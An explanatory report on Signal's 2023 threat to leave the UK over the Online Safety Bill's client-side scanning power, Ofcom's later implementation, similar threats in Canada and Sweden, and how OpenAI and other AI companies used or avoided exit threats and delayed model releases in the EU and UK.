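# Signal's 2023 threat to leave the UK and what it shows about AI companies' threats to leave

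## What did Signal and WhatsApp say they would do, and what did the UK bill ask of them?

Signal is a free messaging app run by a California nonprofit. On 24 February 2023 its president, Meredith Whittaker, told the BBC that Signal "would absolutely, 100% walk" from the United Kingdom if the Online Safety Bill, then before Parliament, forced it to weaken the privacy of its messages. WhatsApp, which is owned by Meta and has far more users, had already said it would not lower its security for any government. Whittaker's remark was an exit threat, a company's statement that it will stop serving a place, or move out of it, if the authorities there impose or enforce a rule. Three months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar remark about the EU's AI law.

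Whittaker threatened to pull Signal out of the UK only if it were ordered to weaken its encryption. Asked whether the bill could jeopardise Signal's ability to offer a service in the UK, Whittaker said that it could, and that Signal would walk "rather than ever undermine the trust that people place in us", according to the BBC's *Signal would 'walk' from UK if Online Safety Bill undermined encryption*. The passing of the bill would not have been enough, since it only gave a regulator a power that it might or might not use. UKTN's *Signal to exit UK if Online Safety Bill harms encryption* records that Whittaker put the same condition to another outlet, and spoke there of leaving any "given region", with no mention of Britain in particular. Techdirt's *Signal* notes that Signal had earlier made the same promise to India, so the threat to the UK was part of a standing policy.

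### How the encryption works and where a scan would sit

End-to-end encryption means that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. When someone picks a photo to send, it is still an ordinary file that anyone holding the phone could open. The app then scrambles it with a key that only the two phones have and sends it through the company's server to the recipient's phone, which turns it back into a picture. Anyone who looks at the file in between, including the company, sees only scrambled data.

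On a service without end-to-end encryption, the company can check the photograph on its server. Usually its software computes a short fingerprint of the image and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. End-to-end encryption prevents this check because the server receives the image only in encrypted form.

Client-side scanning moves the check to the sender's phone, after the sender picks a photograph and before the app encrypts it. The app compares the photograph's fingerprint with the list, or runs software that estimates whether a new image shows abuse. It can block or report the picture if it finds a match, and otherwise encrypts and sends it as before. The BBC noted that Apple once proposed such a system and abandoned it after a backlash.

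Supporters of scanning can therefore correctly say that the encryption stays as it was. Whittaker answered them on Signal's blog on 9 March 2023, in *Standing firm against threats to private and safe communication*. Signal promises its users that nobody else examines what they send, and a check before encryption breaks that promise however good the encryption is. Users cannot inspect the list (Whittaker called such databases "opaque"), and whoever controls it decides what counts as forbidden. Whittaker also argued that any way in for a government is also a way in for criminals and hostile states.

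Part of this argument is true almost by definition, since software acting for someone else examines every picture, even if it finds only that most of them match nothing. The rest is a forecast that governments would lengthen the list or that attackers would exploit the scanner, and whether either happens depends largely on the scanner's design and the law around it. In a letter to Lord Bethell, a peer who had defended the measure, Signal (2023) relied on outside experts for the technical case. Whittaker cited open letters from about 70 UK academics and more than 400 researchers worldwide, and an assessment of candidate scanning tools by REPHRAIN, a research centre that the government itself had chosen.

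### What the regulator could order

The bill gave the power to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. In July 2022 the government proposed to strengthen it (Home Office, *Factsheet*, 2022), and in December ministers moved a new clause to replace the existing one and make those changes (Hansard, 2022). The clause was numbered 104 in 2022, 110 when the Lords began amending the bill and 122 late in the bill's passage. It is now section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023. Articles about "clause 110" and "clause 122" therefore concern the same power. Whittaker wrote to Lord Bethell that the power entered the bill in September 2022, but the Home Office factsheet shows that by July the bill already let Ofcom order scanning of private communications.

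An order under section 121 goes by the name of a Technology Notice. Ofcom can give one to the provider of a search engine or of a "user-to-user" service, a category that takes in social networks and messaging apps. There are two kinds:

- an order to use "accredited" technology to find child sexual abuse content and take it down, or to prevent people from encountering it, in public posts or private messages;
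- an order to use "best endeavours" to develop or source technology that would do this, where nothing suitable exists.

Ofcom can also order the use of accredited technology against terrorism content, but only where users have communicated it publicly, so for private messages the power covers only child abuse material.

Ofcom can issue a notice only if it considers it necessary and proportionate. It must first send the company a warning notice and give it time to respond. Under the Act it must also obtain a report from an independent "skilled person". Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill* reported that ministers added this step in the Lords, after Whittaker's first threat. Before ordering the use of accredited technology, Ofcom must weigh how common the illegal material is on the service, the risk to users' privacy and free expression, and whether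 something less intrusive would work. The company can appeal. Technology counts as accredited only if it meets accuracy standards approved by the Secretary of State, which the government published only in September 2026.

An order to use accredited technology also requires a company, including one that runs an encrypted app, to make any design changes the technology needs. When Ofcom orders a company to develop new technology, the Act does not include privacy, free expression or less intrusive alternatives among the things Ofcom must particularly consider. Signal is more likely to receive this second kind of order, because the government accepted that existing tools might not work on an encrypted service.

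A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The final text, in Schedule 13 of the Online Safety Act 2023, counts "qualifying" revenue, which Ofcom later limited to revenue from the regulated parts of a business. The 10% figure is greater only when revenue exceeds £180 million, so the maximum fine for a small nonprofit is £18 million. Ofcom can also charge a daily penalty until the company complies.

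If the company still refuses, Ofcom can go to court. Under the Act, ignoring a Technology Notice is sufficient grounds for an order that makes payment firms, search engines or advertising networks stop dealing with the service. If that would not prevent significant harm, a judge can make an access restriction order, which requires internet providers or app stores to impede British users' access. The state can therefore shut an app out of the UK even if the company does not choose to leave.

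### The case for the power

In 2021 technology companies worldwide reported over 29 million suspected cases of child sexual abuse material, containing 85 million images and videos. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, gave those figures in *Online Safety Bill* (2022) and said that such reports led British police to arrest or interview an average of about 800 suspects a month and safeguard around 1,000 children, some of them six months old. Every one of those cases began with a company that could see the material. If a large platform encrypts its messages end to end without replacing the old checks, the reports will stop even though the abuse continues.

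The Home Office also argued that, without the new power, a company could choose a design that stopped it from seeing what users sent, then say that no detection tool worked with that design. It would have no incentive to look for one. The department insisted that Ofcom could not make platforms stop using end-to-end encryption, and that any steps Ofcom ordered would have to be proportionate. It believed that privacy and detection could coexist, and had set up a fund to develop detection tools.

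Child-protection groups agreed. The Internet Watch Foundation backed the stronger power as soon as ministers announced it, in *Changes to UK Government’s Online Safety Bill welcomed* (2022). The NSPCC, a children's charity, responded to Whittaker's interview by telling the BBC that companies should have to disrupt abuse, then at record levels, in encrypted messages too. The charity also counted 34,000 online grooming crimes in police records since 2017. Grooming happens largely in conversation, which a list of known images would do little to detect, so that figure supports a much broader scan than the simple one described above.

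In April 2023 a member of the Lords asked the government what it made of reports that WhatsApp and Signal would withdraw from the UK. Viscount Camrose replied for the government on 10 May that the bill did not require or allow "the routine scanning of all private messages" (Camrose, 2023, *Signal and WhatsApp*). He said Ofcom could require "highly accurate" technology only as a last resort, where no other measure would be equally effective, and in private messages only against child abuse content. He did not assess whether the two apps would leave or how their leaving would affect British users.

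Camrose's assurance is true of the country as a whole, because each notice binds only one service. But a scanner on that service has to check every picture to find the illegal ones.

Opponents also doubted that scanning would protect many children. Whittaker told the BBC that most abuse takes place in families and communities, and pointed to work by Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, that favoured better-funded child protection over technical fixes. ARTICLE 19's *UK* says that scanning private chats would probably breach human rights law. The free-expression group joined more than 80 organisations, academics and security experts in warning about the bill. Patel's figures show that reports from services that can read users' messages lead to arrests, but not how many of those arrests a scanner on encrypted phones would preserve or how many innocent people it would flag.

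The government and Signal disagreed most about whether anyone could build a way to detect abuse while keeping messages private. The government thought a company might find one if ordered to. Signal thought this was impossible, so it read "best endeavours" as an order to spend money on breaking its own product. The bill did not settle the disagreement, because it contained no explicit protection for encryption.

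### Leaving, refusing, and staying reachable

Press reports in 2023 conflated three things a company might do. It can leave by switching off its own service in the country. It can stay, refuse the order and let the government fine or block it. Or it can help its users get round a block. A company that leaves cuts off its own users, but if it stays and is blocked, a court cuts them off at Ofcom's request and the government has to answer for it.

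Accounts of the apps' plans soon became confused. On 10 March, ISPreview's *Hard Choices for UK Gov* (2023) reported that both apps would prefer to be blocked. By 24 April, Schneier's *UK Threatens End-to-End Encryption* (2023) said that both would stop their UK services.

Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said on a visit to Britain in March 2023 that WhatsApp would refuse to comply if the bill required it to weaken encryption. Silicon UK reported Cathcart's further remarks that some countries block WhatsApp, that Iran had done so recently, and that this was "the reality of shipping a secure product". No liberal democracy had yet done so. Cathcart's reason for refusing was that the product is the same everywhere. IET's *WhatsApp would refuse to comply with Online Safety Bill* quoted Cathcart's argument that 98% of WhatsApp's users live outside the UK, and that it would be "an odd choice"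 to lower their security for the sake of one country. The same article said WhatsApp would prefer to leave, but nothing it quoted from Cathcart supports that. Cathcart was daring the government to block an app that, by Ofcom's count, more than seven in ten British adults online were using.

Whittaker's position varied more. In February she said Signal would "walk". The blog post of 9 March did not mention leaving. It described how the organisation and its supporters set up proxies when Iran blocked Signal, and included a promise to "do everything in our power" to keep people in the UK connected too. A proxy is a computer that relays traffic from the user's phone, so an internet provider that blocks Signal's own servers cannot easily spot the connection. Volunteers run the proxies, and Signal's *Proxy please* advises sharing their addresses privately so that censors do not find them. In April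 Whittaker repeated the pledge not to weaken privacy. The Independent, in *New online safety laws could backfire badly, says messaging app boss*, took this to mean that Signal might have to withdraw but would try to keep the service working if it did.

Signal could do both if "leaving" means giving up any formal presence in the country while British users continue to connect from their side. Whittaker did not say this explicitly. Signal could also still be subject to a Technology Notice after such an exit, since a notice can cover a service's operation abroad so far as it affects UK users.

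The joint open letter of 17 April 2023 did not clarify what Signal and WhatsApp would do. Whittaker and Cathcart signed it with the heads of the encrypted messaging services Element, Session, Threema, Viber and Wire. In the letter, which Wire's *Open letter to the British government on the Online Safety Bill* reproduces, they argued that the bill could allow "routine, general and indiscriminate surveillance" and that there could be no separate British version of end-to-end encryption, and they asked ministers to rewrite the bill. The letter made no threat, as the German outlet netzpolitik.org pointed out in *Große Messenger stemmen sich gemeinsam gegen britische Chatkontrolle*.

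At a conference in Utah in July, Whittaker took a position closer to Cathcart's, saying, "They would order us to implement it. We would not." She was refusing to comply, but didn't say who would then switch off the service. *Signal president says company will not comply* (Robison, 2023) nonetheless reported that both companies would quit the UK if the bill became law, which changed refusing into leaving and dropped the condition. The headline of Marketplace's *Signal will leave the UK* (2023), published on 1 September, also dropped the condition. In the interview itself, Whittaker said that Signal would leave if the only alternative was to undermine its encryption, and that she hoped an amendment would prevent that choice.

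Parliament passed the bill later that month, amid disputed reports that ministers had scaled the power back. Signal stayed, which was consistent with the condition it had set for leaving. Shortly afterwards, Whittaker said at a technology conference that Signal would leave "the U.K. or any jurisdiction" if the only alternative were a back door in its encryption, adding, "And that's never not true." Schneier (2023), in *Signal Will Leave the UK Rather Than Add a Backdoor*, called the remarks "totally expected".

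## Did the threat change what the UK did?

Parliament gave Ofcom the power that Signal had objected to, and the Act has no clause protecting encryption. Between Whittaker's threat in February 2023 and the bill's passage that September, the government added a step that Ofcom must take before giving a Technology Notice and offered a spoken assurance about when Ofcom would give one.

In July, the government added the extra step by amending the bill to require that Ofcom first obtain a report from a "skilled person". Computer Weekly reported that Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, the minister speaking for the bill in the Lords, said this would supplement Ofcom's expertise. Ofcom chooses the person and must consider the report when deciding whether a notice is necessary and proportionate, but it does not have to follow the advice.

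Some peers wanted much more. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, proposed banning any requirement that would weaken or remove end-to-end encryption, which would have given Signal what it wanted. Lord Stevenson, for Labour, proposed that a judicial commissioner should hear from the company and approve each notice. The Lords did not consider Moylan's amendment, and Stevenson did not press his.

### The statement of 6 September 2023

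The bill reached its last stage in the Lords on 6 September. Before the debate, the Financial Times reported that ministers would "concede" that they would not use the power on messaging apps until scanning was "technically feasible". The newspaper described the move as an attempt to end a stand-off with companies that had threatened to leave, including WhatsApp. *U.K. Government Says It Will Not Require Tech Companies to Use Impossible*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, compared that report with a transcript of what Parkinson said and found the two hard to reconcile.

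Parkinson told the Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only "where technically feasible" and where the technology had been accredited as accurate. If no suitable technology existed, Ofcom could not require its use, but it could still order a company to make best endeavours to develop or find some. He called this "our longstanding policy position".

Moylan asked Parkinson which part of clause 122 made technical feasibility a condition, since the clause did not contain those words. According to Hansard, Parkinson replied that Ofcom could not require the technology unless it met minimum standards of accuracy and had privacy safeguards. But accuracy is a different test from feasibility, because a scanner may be very good at recognising abuse images and still be impossible to add to a particular app without destroying the app's privacy. Moylan also asked what would happen if a company said it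 had done its best and Ofcom did not believe it. He complained that Ofcom or the courts, rather than Parliament, would decide.

Some press reports overstated the change. The clause went through unchanged that day, as Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk* reported, but Computing's *Government quietly U turns to avoid big tech showdown* said that the Lords had amended it. The government denied any U-turn. A spokesperson told BBC News, in *Government denies U-turn on encrypted messaging row*, that the power had always been a last resort and that companies could develop the detection tools.

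Whittaker nevertheless called the statement a "win" and "much better than nothing", and asked for stronger commitments in the bill itself. Other opponents were less pleased. Matthew Hodgson, who runs the British messaging company Element, said it only allowed for scanning in future "rather than scanning today". Two child-protection groups that supported the power also thought nothing had changed. The Internet Watch Foundation said the technology already existed, and the NSPCC told UKTN (2023) that the statement "does not change the requirements in the legislation".

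Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, took a middle view. He told the BBC that the government was still taking the power, but with so many conditions that he did not think Ofcom could ever use it. His prediction depended partly on a condition that Parliament had not enacted.

### Was the threat the cause?

The Financial Times report is the best evidence that the threat worked, because it relied on people briefed on the plan and gave the stand-off as the reason for it. The government also said it had met Meta (WhatsApp's owner), TikTok and Microsoft two days before the statement. It said the meeting was about the dangers sexual offenders pose to children, which could easily have included encryption.

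Ministers had also become less confident about the technology. In an earlier *Letter to Peers*, the government said it had "seen companies develop such solutions" for encrypted platforms. By September it said only that companies could develop them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, called this "a notable step back". It also cited press reports that officials had privately admitted that no existing tool could examine encrypted messages while respecting privacy.

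However, Parkinson had said almost the same thing six weeks before. In a letter to all peers dated 25 July, he wrote that Ofcom could require technology on an encrypted service only "when it is technically feasible" and accurate enough. The letter also contained the sentence about Ofcom being unable to require technology that did not exist. *Disappointment as peers fail to protect privacy on encrypted chats*, the campaign group Open Rights Group's response to the July debate, called this the government's "standard answer". Parkinson was also franker in the letter than in the September statement, writing that Ofcom could require client-side scanning if the technology was accredited and complied with data protection law.

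So the September statement was largely a repetition, made to a bigger audience. Ministers probably didn't adopt a new policy in the first week of September to keep the apps in the country. The threat could still have had an effect, because it was already five months old by July and could have influenced the letter too.

Many others were pressing the government at the same time. Nearly 70 UK security and privacy researchers had warned against the plan in an open letter. Apple came out against the bill in June, as EFF noted, and ARTICLE 19 issued another warning just before the final Lords debate. The July amendment looks more like a weak version of the outside check on Ofcom that peers were asking for than like anything Signal had demanded.

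These pressures were connected to the threat, though. Baroness Fox, who opposed the scanning power, argued in the Lords that driving out companies such as WhatsApp would damage Rishi Sunak's ambition to make Britain a technology superpower. Critics in Parliament could use the threat this way whether or not ministers feared it.

Lord Allan, a Liberal Democrat peer and former Facebook executive, had described the dispute as a game of chicken. According to Computer Weekly, he said the government was being "intentionally ambiguous", hoping companies would "blink first" and bring in scanning tools voluntarily. If so, neither side gave way, since the companies did not add scanners and the government kept its power. The BBC reported a similar interpretation of the September statement, that it let both sides avoid losing face.

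Internal papers could settle much of this, especially the advice to ministers on the July amendment and the September statement, and any notes of the meeting with Meta. If officials gave the loss of WhatsApp or Signal as a reason to act, the threat mattered. If they relied on technical advice that scanning would not work, the researchers probably deserve more of the credit. The date ministers first used the "technically feasible" line about this power would also help, because Whittaker's threat cannot have produced the line if they were using it before February 2023.

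On the public evidence, the exit threats probably helped bring about a prominent public assurance, but there is no good sign that they changed the Act. It is even harder to credit Signal in particular, because a minister who feared losing a messaging app would have worried mostly about WhatsApp, which was far bigger and had threatened to disobey rather than leave.

### What Ofcom has done with the power

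Parliament passed the bill on 19 September 2023 (SCL, *Online Safety Bill finally gets Parliamentary approval*, 2023). Before Ofcom could use the power, it had to advise the Secretary of State on minimum standards of accuracy for detection technology and write guidance on how it would use notices.

Ofcom consulted on both from December 2024 to March 2025 and received more than 800 responses, 782 of them through an Open Rights Group campaign for end-to-end encryption. In its annual report on notices for 2025, published in February 2026, Ofcom said that this part of the regime "is not active".

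Ofcom published its advice and final guidance on 8 May 2026. The annexes, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), show that Moylan had read the clause correctly. In them, Ofcom says it will consider whether a notice is technically feasible for the company, "although not required to under the Act". Parliament included technical feasibility in the principles for Ofcom's codes of practice, which recommend safety measures to whole classes of services, but did not include it for notices.

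Parkinson's assurance therefore survives as Ofcom policy. It carries some weight, because Ofcom must have regard to its own guidance when deciding whether to issue a notice. But Ofcom can revise the guidance without going back to Parliament, and even under the current version it must only consider feasibility and is not barred from issuing a notice when compliance isn't feasible.

Accreditation will not protect encryption either. Ofcom advised that an assessor should audit the developer's evidence that a product is accurate and reliable. It dropped the idea of also testing competing products independently. Several respondents wanted the audit to cover the harm a product might do to end-to-end encryption. Ofcom declined, saying that such risks depend on where a company uses the product and that it would weigh them when considering a notice to a particular service. A scanner could therefore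 become "accredited technology" before anyone had officially examined its effect on an app like Signal.

The Secretary of State had still not approved the standards on 28 July 2026, when Ofcom last updated its plan for implementing the Act. The government published them in September. Ofcom could not have issued a Technology Notice before then, so any report of an earlier order to scan is mistaken. There is no official record of a notice since.

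Before Ofcom can order a company to use a particular product, Ofcom or a body it appoints must set up an accreditation process and accredit that product. Ofcom must then complete the Act's checks for the individual service, including the skilled person's report and the warning notice. Such an order can last up to three years.

Ofcom has fewer steps left before it can order a company to develop or source new technology. The company would have to aim for the published standards, but no product needs to have met them yet. Ofcom plans to use its powers after accreditation, which suggests that it is in no hurry. Legally, though, it could issue this order, which Signal is more likely to receive, sooner than an order to use accredited technology.

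### What companies did when UK demands came

Signal has not yet had to choose, but other companies have faced demands from the UK. In the best-known case, the government used the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs state surveillance, to order Apple to create a back door into encrypted data. Apple responded in 2025 by withdrawing the advanced encryption option for iCloud, its online storage and backup service, from the UK. TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026* notes that the Online Safety Act played no part in this.

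Apple withdrew only in part. It kept its service in the UK but withheld its strongest protection for stored data from customers there. This let it avoid building the back door without losing those customers. Without that protection, Apple holds the keys to users' backups and photos and can hand over the contents when the law requires it. Signal could not easily withdraw in part, because encrypted messaging is nearly all it offers.

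Some small companies did leave. TechRadar reported that two file-hosting services, Krakenfiles and Nippydrive, were quitting the UK as Ofcom pressed such sites to look for child abuse material. Both offered end-to-end encryption, and TechRadar suggested they might have left to protect it. They may equally have decided that British users were not worth the cost of complying. Neither had received a Technology Notice, and Ofcom's codes cannot recommend scanning private communications.

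Ofcom did not back down after these services left. It reported that many large and medium-sized file-sharing services had adopted detection technology voluntarily while others had left, and it planned to extend its work to more services in 2026. The government loses very little when a small file host leaves, much less than it would if an app that millions of people use every day left. A regulator may even count a file host's departure as a success if the site carried a lot of abuse material.

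### Scanning by the phone instead of the app

In June 2026 the government announced a plan that could make an app's refusal matter much less. It gave Apple and Google three months to detect and block nude images on children's phones and tablets, or face legislation. The protection would cover the camera, search and messaging, including apps made by other companies. Adults could turn it off by proving their age. TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026) reported that the legislation could bring fines for companies and criminal liability for executives.

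Apple already had a similar feature, which looks for nude images on the device, blurs them and warns the child. The government wanted something compulsory that would make it impossible for a child to take, view or send a nude picture. It aimed to prevent grooming and sexual blackmail, and cited an Internet Watch Foundation figure that 91% of online child sexual abuse reports in 2024 involved images the children had made themselves.

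Signal responded with a statement called "Surveillance Is Not Safety". Signal argued that a system built to inspect private content for one purpose never stays limited to that purpose, and that this one would give Apple, Google and Microsoft still more control over people's personal information. On 9 September the government said that Apple and Google had made progress but not enough, and that it would legislate. It would reconsider if the companies introduced their own solutions, according to the culture department's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026).

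An exit threat from Signal would have little force against a rule for phone makers, because the rule wouldn't require Signal to do anything. If Signal left, Apple and Google would still have to install the filter, and Signal's former users would encounter it in whatever app they used next. Signal could refuse to run on phones with the filter, but it would then abandon its users over software it hadn't written and couldn't remove. Apple and Google have the leverage, and for them leaving would mean giving up the British phone market.

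Signal would have more leverage over a second proposal in the September announcement. The government is exploring a law that could require apps used by children to block nudity themselves. If the law covered private messengers, Signal would again have to decide whether to comply, and its threat to leave would matter as it did in 2023.

### The same threat in other countries

Signal has since made the same threat elsewhere. In February 2025 Whittaker told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that Signal would leave Sweden if a proposed law on storing messages forced it to weaken its encryption. That October she said the same about the EU's proposal for scanning private messages.

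Signal has used the threat most persistently in Canada. Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, would make electronic services keep metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, and would give the police and the intelligence service more power to obtain it. Signal keeps only a user's phone number and the times when the account was created and last connected. In May 2026 it threatened to leave. In June the public safety minister cut the proposed retention period from a year to six months, but Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation pointed out that any retention requirement would greatly increase what Signal stores.

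On 5 October Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice-president for strategy and global affairs, repeated the threat to senators and other lawmakers. Tiwari said the bill could also be used to demand encryption keys or targeted changes to the app, and that it "would fundamentally break Signal", according to BetaKit's *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won't comply with Bill C-22* (2026). A spokesman for the minister denied that the bill would require companies to decrypt end-to-end encrypted services or build back doors.

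Apple, Google and the Canadian Bar Association also objected, raising concerns with the Senate committee in November, according to *No Compromise* (2026) by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist. The committee then made 11 amendments. It added a requirement that obligations be "necessary and proportionate" and tightened the definition of a systemic vulnerability, but it kept compulsory metadata retention, as Geist reported in *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026).

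On 3 December the full Senate voted 49 to 13 against an amendment that would have stopped the government from using the relevant part of the bill to make companies weaken end-to-end encryption. Senator Tony Dean, who opposed the amendment, argued that it would erode powers police needed and also that it was unnecessary because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption. Asked whether both could be true, Dean answered, "I obviously believe it can." *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist 2026) takes its title from that exchange. The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 and sent it back to the House of Commons. The government still opposed the "necessary and proportionate" requirement.

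Canadian legislators, like British ones, have so far added procedural safeguards but refused to write protection for encryption into the law. The Canadians did this after Signal had told committees of both chambers that it would leave. The threat might have contributed to the shorter retention period, but many others had also criticised the bill, and the change did not remove Signal's objection.

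Tiwari told BetaKit that Signal had never deliberately cut off any country. It had refused to comply with orders from countries such as Russia and China, which then told their internet providers to throttle the app. Tiwari said Canada would have to do something similar before Canadians lost access. Tiwari thought a stalemate, in which Signal refused to comply and the government left it alone, was possible but very unlikely because of the powers in the bill.

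## What have AI companies threatened, and what did they do?

OpenAI had already blocked ChatGPT users in Italy when Sam Altman spoke of leaving the EU. It did so in late March 2023, after Italy's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data. OpenAI restored the service in April, saying it had "addressed or clarified" the objections, according to *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024).

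Altman made his remark on 24 May, after a panel discussion at University College London. He said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, adding that there were "technical limits to what's possible". *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Altman had many criticisms of the draft but called the law "not inherently flawed".

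Altman's main objection was to the draft AI Act's "high risk" category. The draft sorted AI systems largely by what people used them for. Software that screened job applicants was high risk, for example, so its maker would have had to manage the risks, check the quality of the data and provide for human oversight. A model like GPT-4 has no single use, since one customer may ask it for recipes and another may build a hiring tool on it. Under the draft's wording at the time, the EU might have classed the model itself as high risk, whatever customers did with it. OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high risk.

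Altman's statement can be read as a simple point that a company that cannot obey a law has to stop doing whatever the law covers, and he had said that OpenAI would try to obey. Whittaker's statement about Signal was stronger, because Signal could have put a scanner in its app and was refusing to. But Altman was also arguing for a different law. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reported that he told Reuters the draft "would be overregulating" and that he had heard it would be "pulled back". Legislators were still editing the text, so a public warning about leaving put some pressure on them, whatever he intended.

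European politicians took Altman's statement as a threat. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the internal market, said that the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the draft, told Reuters that legislators should not let American companies blackmail them. She said that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on transparency and safety, its systems were not fit for the European market. By that reasoning, the law would be working as intended if OpenAI left because it could not comply.

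On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and of course had "no plans to leave". DW called this a U-turn. The tweet did not strictly contradict his earlier warning, since a company can have no plans to leave and still expect to stop operating if it cannot comply. But he dropped the warning within two days, without waiting for any change to the draft.

### What the final AI Act required

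OpenAI got much of what it wanted on the high-risk category. The final Act, in force since August 2024, does not treat a general-purpose model as high risk in itself. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model must meet the high-risk rules for the tool. Under separate rules, the model's maker must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

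Makers of the most powerful models have to do more. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which the leading companies' main models exceed. The maker must then test the model, assess and reduce the risk of serious harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties affect OpenAI more than most companies, so OpenAI was far from getting everything it wanted in the final law.

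OpenAI's lobbying may have contributed to the change. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, which Time later published, the company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction. Altman's remark is a much less likely cause, because committees of the European Parliament had voted for separate duties for such models on 11 May 2023, thirteen days before he spoke. Late that year, the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which had votes on the law, pressed for lighter rules on these models, partly for the sake of European developers such as France's Mistral.

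Moving its offices would not have freed OpenAI from these duties, because the Act applies to any provider whose models reach users in the EU, wherever the provider is based (Nagrath, 2026, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*). A company that threatens to leave can therefore escape the Act only by giving up its European users. Nagrath, writing for a Washington think tank, thinks the Act's reach burdens American companies unfairly and could deter investment.

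OpenAI stayed. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how a company can show that it meets the duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, but it did not leave either. Meta's choice looks a little like WhatsApp's position in Britain, to stay and refuse, but it was much less risky because a company that did not sign the code could still comply with the Act in some other way.

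### OpenAI and California

The second case concerned OpenAI's home state, California, and "leaving" had a different meaning there. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to reorganise so that investors could hold ordinary shares in its business. It needed to do this to secure $19 billion of funding. The attorneys general of California, where it had its headquarters, and Delaware, where it was incorporated, were examining whether the plan complied with charity law. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labour unions was trying to stop the plan.

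In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed moving out of California if the state obstructed the plan. The newspaper's unnamed sources called the move a "last-ditch" option (SFist, 2025). A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI thus never publicly threatened to leave. If its leaders made such a threat at all, they did so in private or by letting it reach the state through the press.

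OpenAI was considering moving only its headquarters out of California, so Californians would have kept ChatGPT, but the state stood to lose jobs and tax revenue. It is unclear how much state oversight OpenAI would have escaped by leaving, because California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit was already a Delaware corporation.

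Before he had a deal, Altman reportedly told Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, in a call that OpenAI would neither leave the state nor sue if Bonta blocked the restructuring. Asianet Newsable took this from a later Wall Street Journal report, which also said that Bonta had been ready to go to court. Bonta instead reached an agreement with OpenAI, which completed the restructuring in late October.

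Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had "pledged to remain in California". The signed agreement, which the California Attorney General (2025) published, is weaker. It says that the nonprofit and the new for-profit company will have their headquarters in California, subject to the nonprofit's mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. It also requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state. This requirement implies that the headquarters could still move if the directors conclude that their duties require it.

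The possibility of losing OpenAI may still have helped the company. OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as central to California's economy, and San Francisco's mayor called Bonta to stress that the company was based in the city. The agreement says that OpenAI generates thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state. But Bonta obtained safeguards for the nonprofit's control and for a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. There is no record of what he would have demanded from a company that nobody expected to move, so we cannot tell whether he settled for less.

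### Withholding a model

AI companies have often delayed or withheld a model or feature rather than leave, a partial withdrawal like Apple's in Britain. Meta is the clearest example. In April 2025 it released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and its chatbot reached WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram users in the EU 18 months after it reached Americans, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Google's AI summaries of search results arrived in the EU nine months late, and at first only in some countries.

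*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation based in Britain, gives the fullest count of delayed releases. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason when it did not.

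They found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Most releases arrived on time, and the strongest models usually did too. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a standard index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus in 2024, but European developers could build on the model from the first day.

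The researchers tentatively judged that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release. (The 68 cases seem to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26.) Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than text-only models.

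Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law after Brexit, yet had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to explain how they apply to language models. If that is right, companies were responding to how regulators enforced and explained the law, as well as to the law itself.

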